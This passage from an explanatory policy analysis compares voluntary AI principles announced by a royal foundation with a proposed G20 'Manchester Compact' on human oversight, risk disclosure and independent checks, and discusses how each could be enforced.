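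The foundation announced no way to check what companies do and no penalty for ignoring the principles. British newspapers called them the King's "Machina Carta", after Magna Carta, which the barons of 1215 chose 25 of their number to enforce. Thesis9 suggests that people could later quote the principles back at the companies. This benefit is modest, and would be larger if each company had signed.

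Sir John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, came closest to describing what compliance would involve. Engineers would have to establish who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, test and monitor the system as it changes, and be ready to intervene when something goes wrong. A company could make each of these a promise that outsiders can check, for example by naming the executive who approves each release.

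### The proposed Manchester Compact

The British government has a separate plan. On 30 November 2026, four days before the reception at Buckingham Palace, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

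Like the Dumfries House Principles, the compact puts human control first and asks that AI do some good. Like the accord, it includes independent checks. Unlike both, it would have governments make the promises, and a government can pass a law to make its companies comply.

Burnham seems in no hurry to legislate. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, published by Business Quarter in December, reports that the prime minister wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. British companies would therefore have no new legal duties until after the G20 talks, and perhaps not then. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and members that disagree about regulation may find it easiest to agree on general wording, as they did in 2019.

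The four subjects Burnham listed do not include how much risk is acceptable. The Manchester talks would be an obvious place to return to the shared risk thresholds that governments planned in Seoul, since independent checks are far more useful against a limit governments have agreed than against one each company chose for itself.
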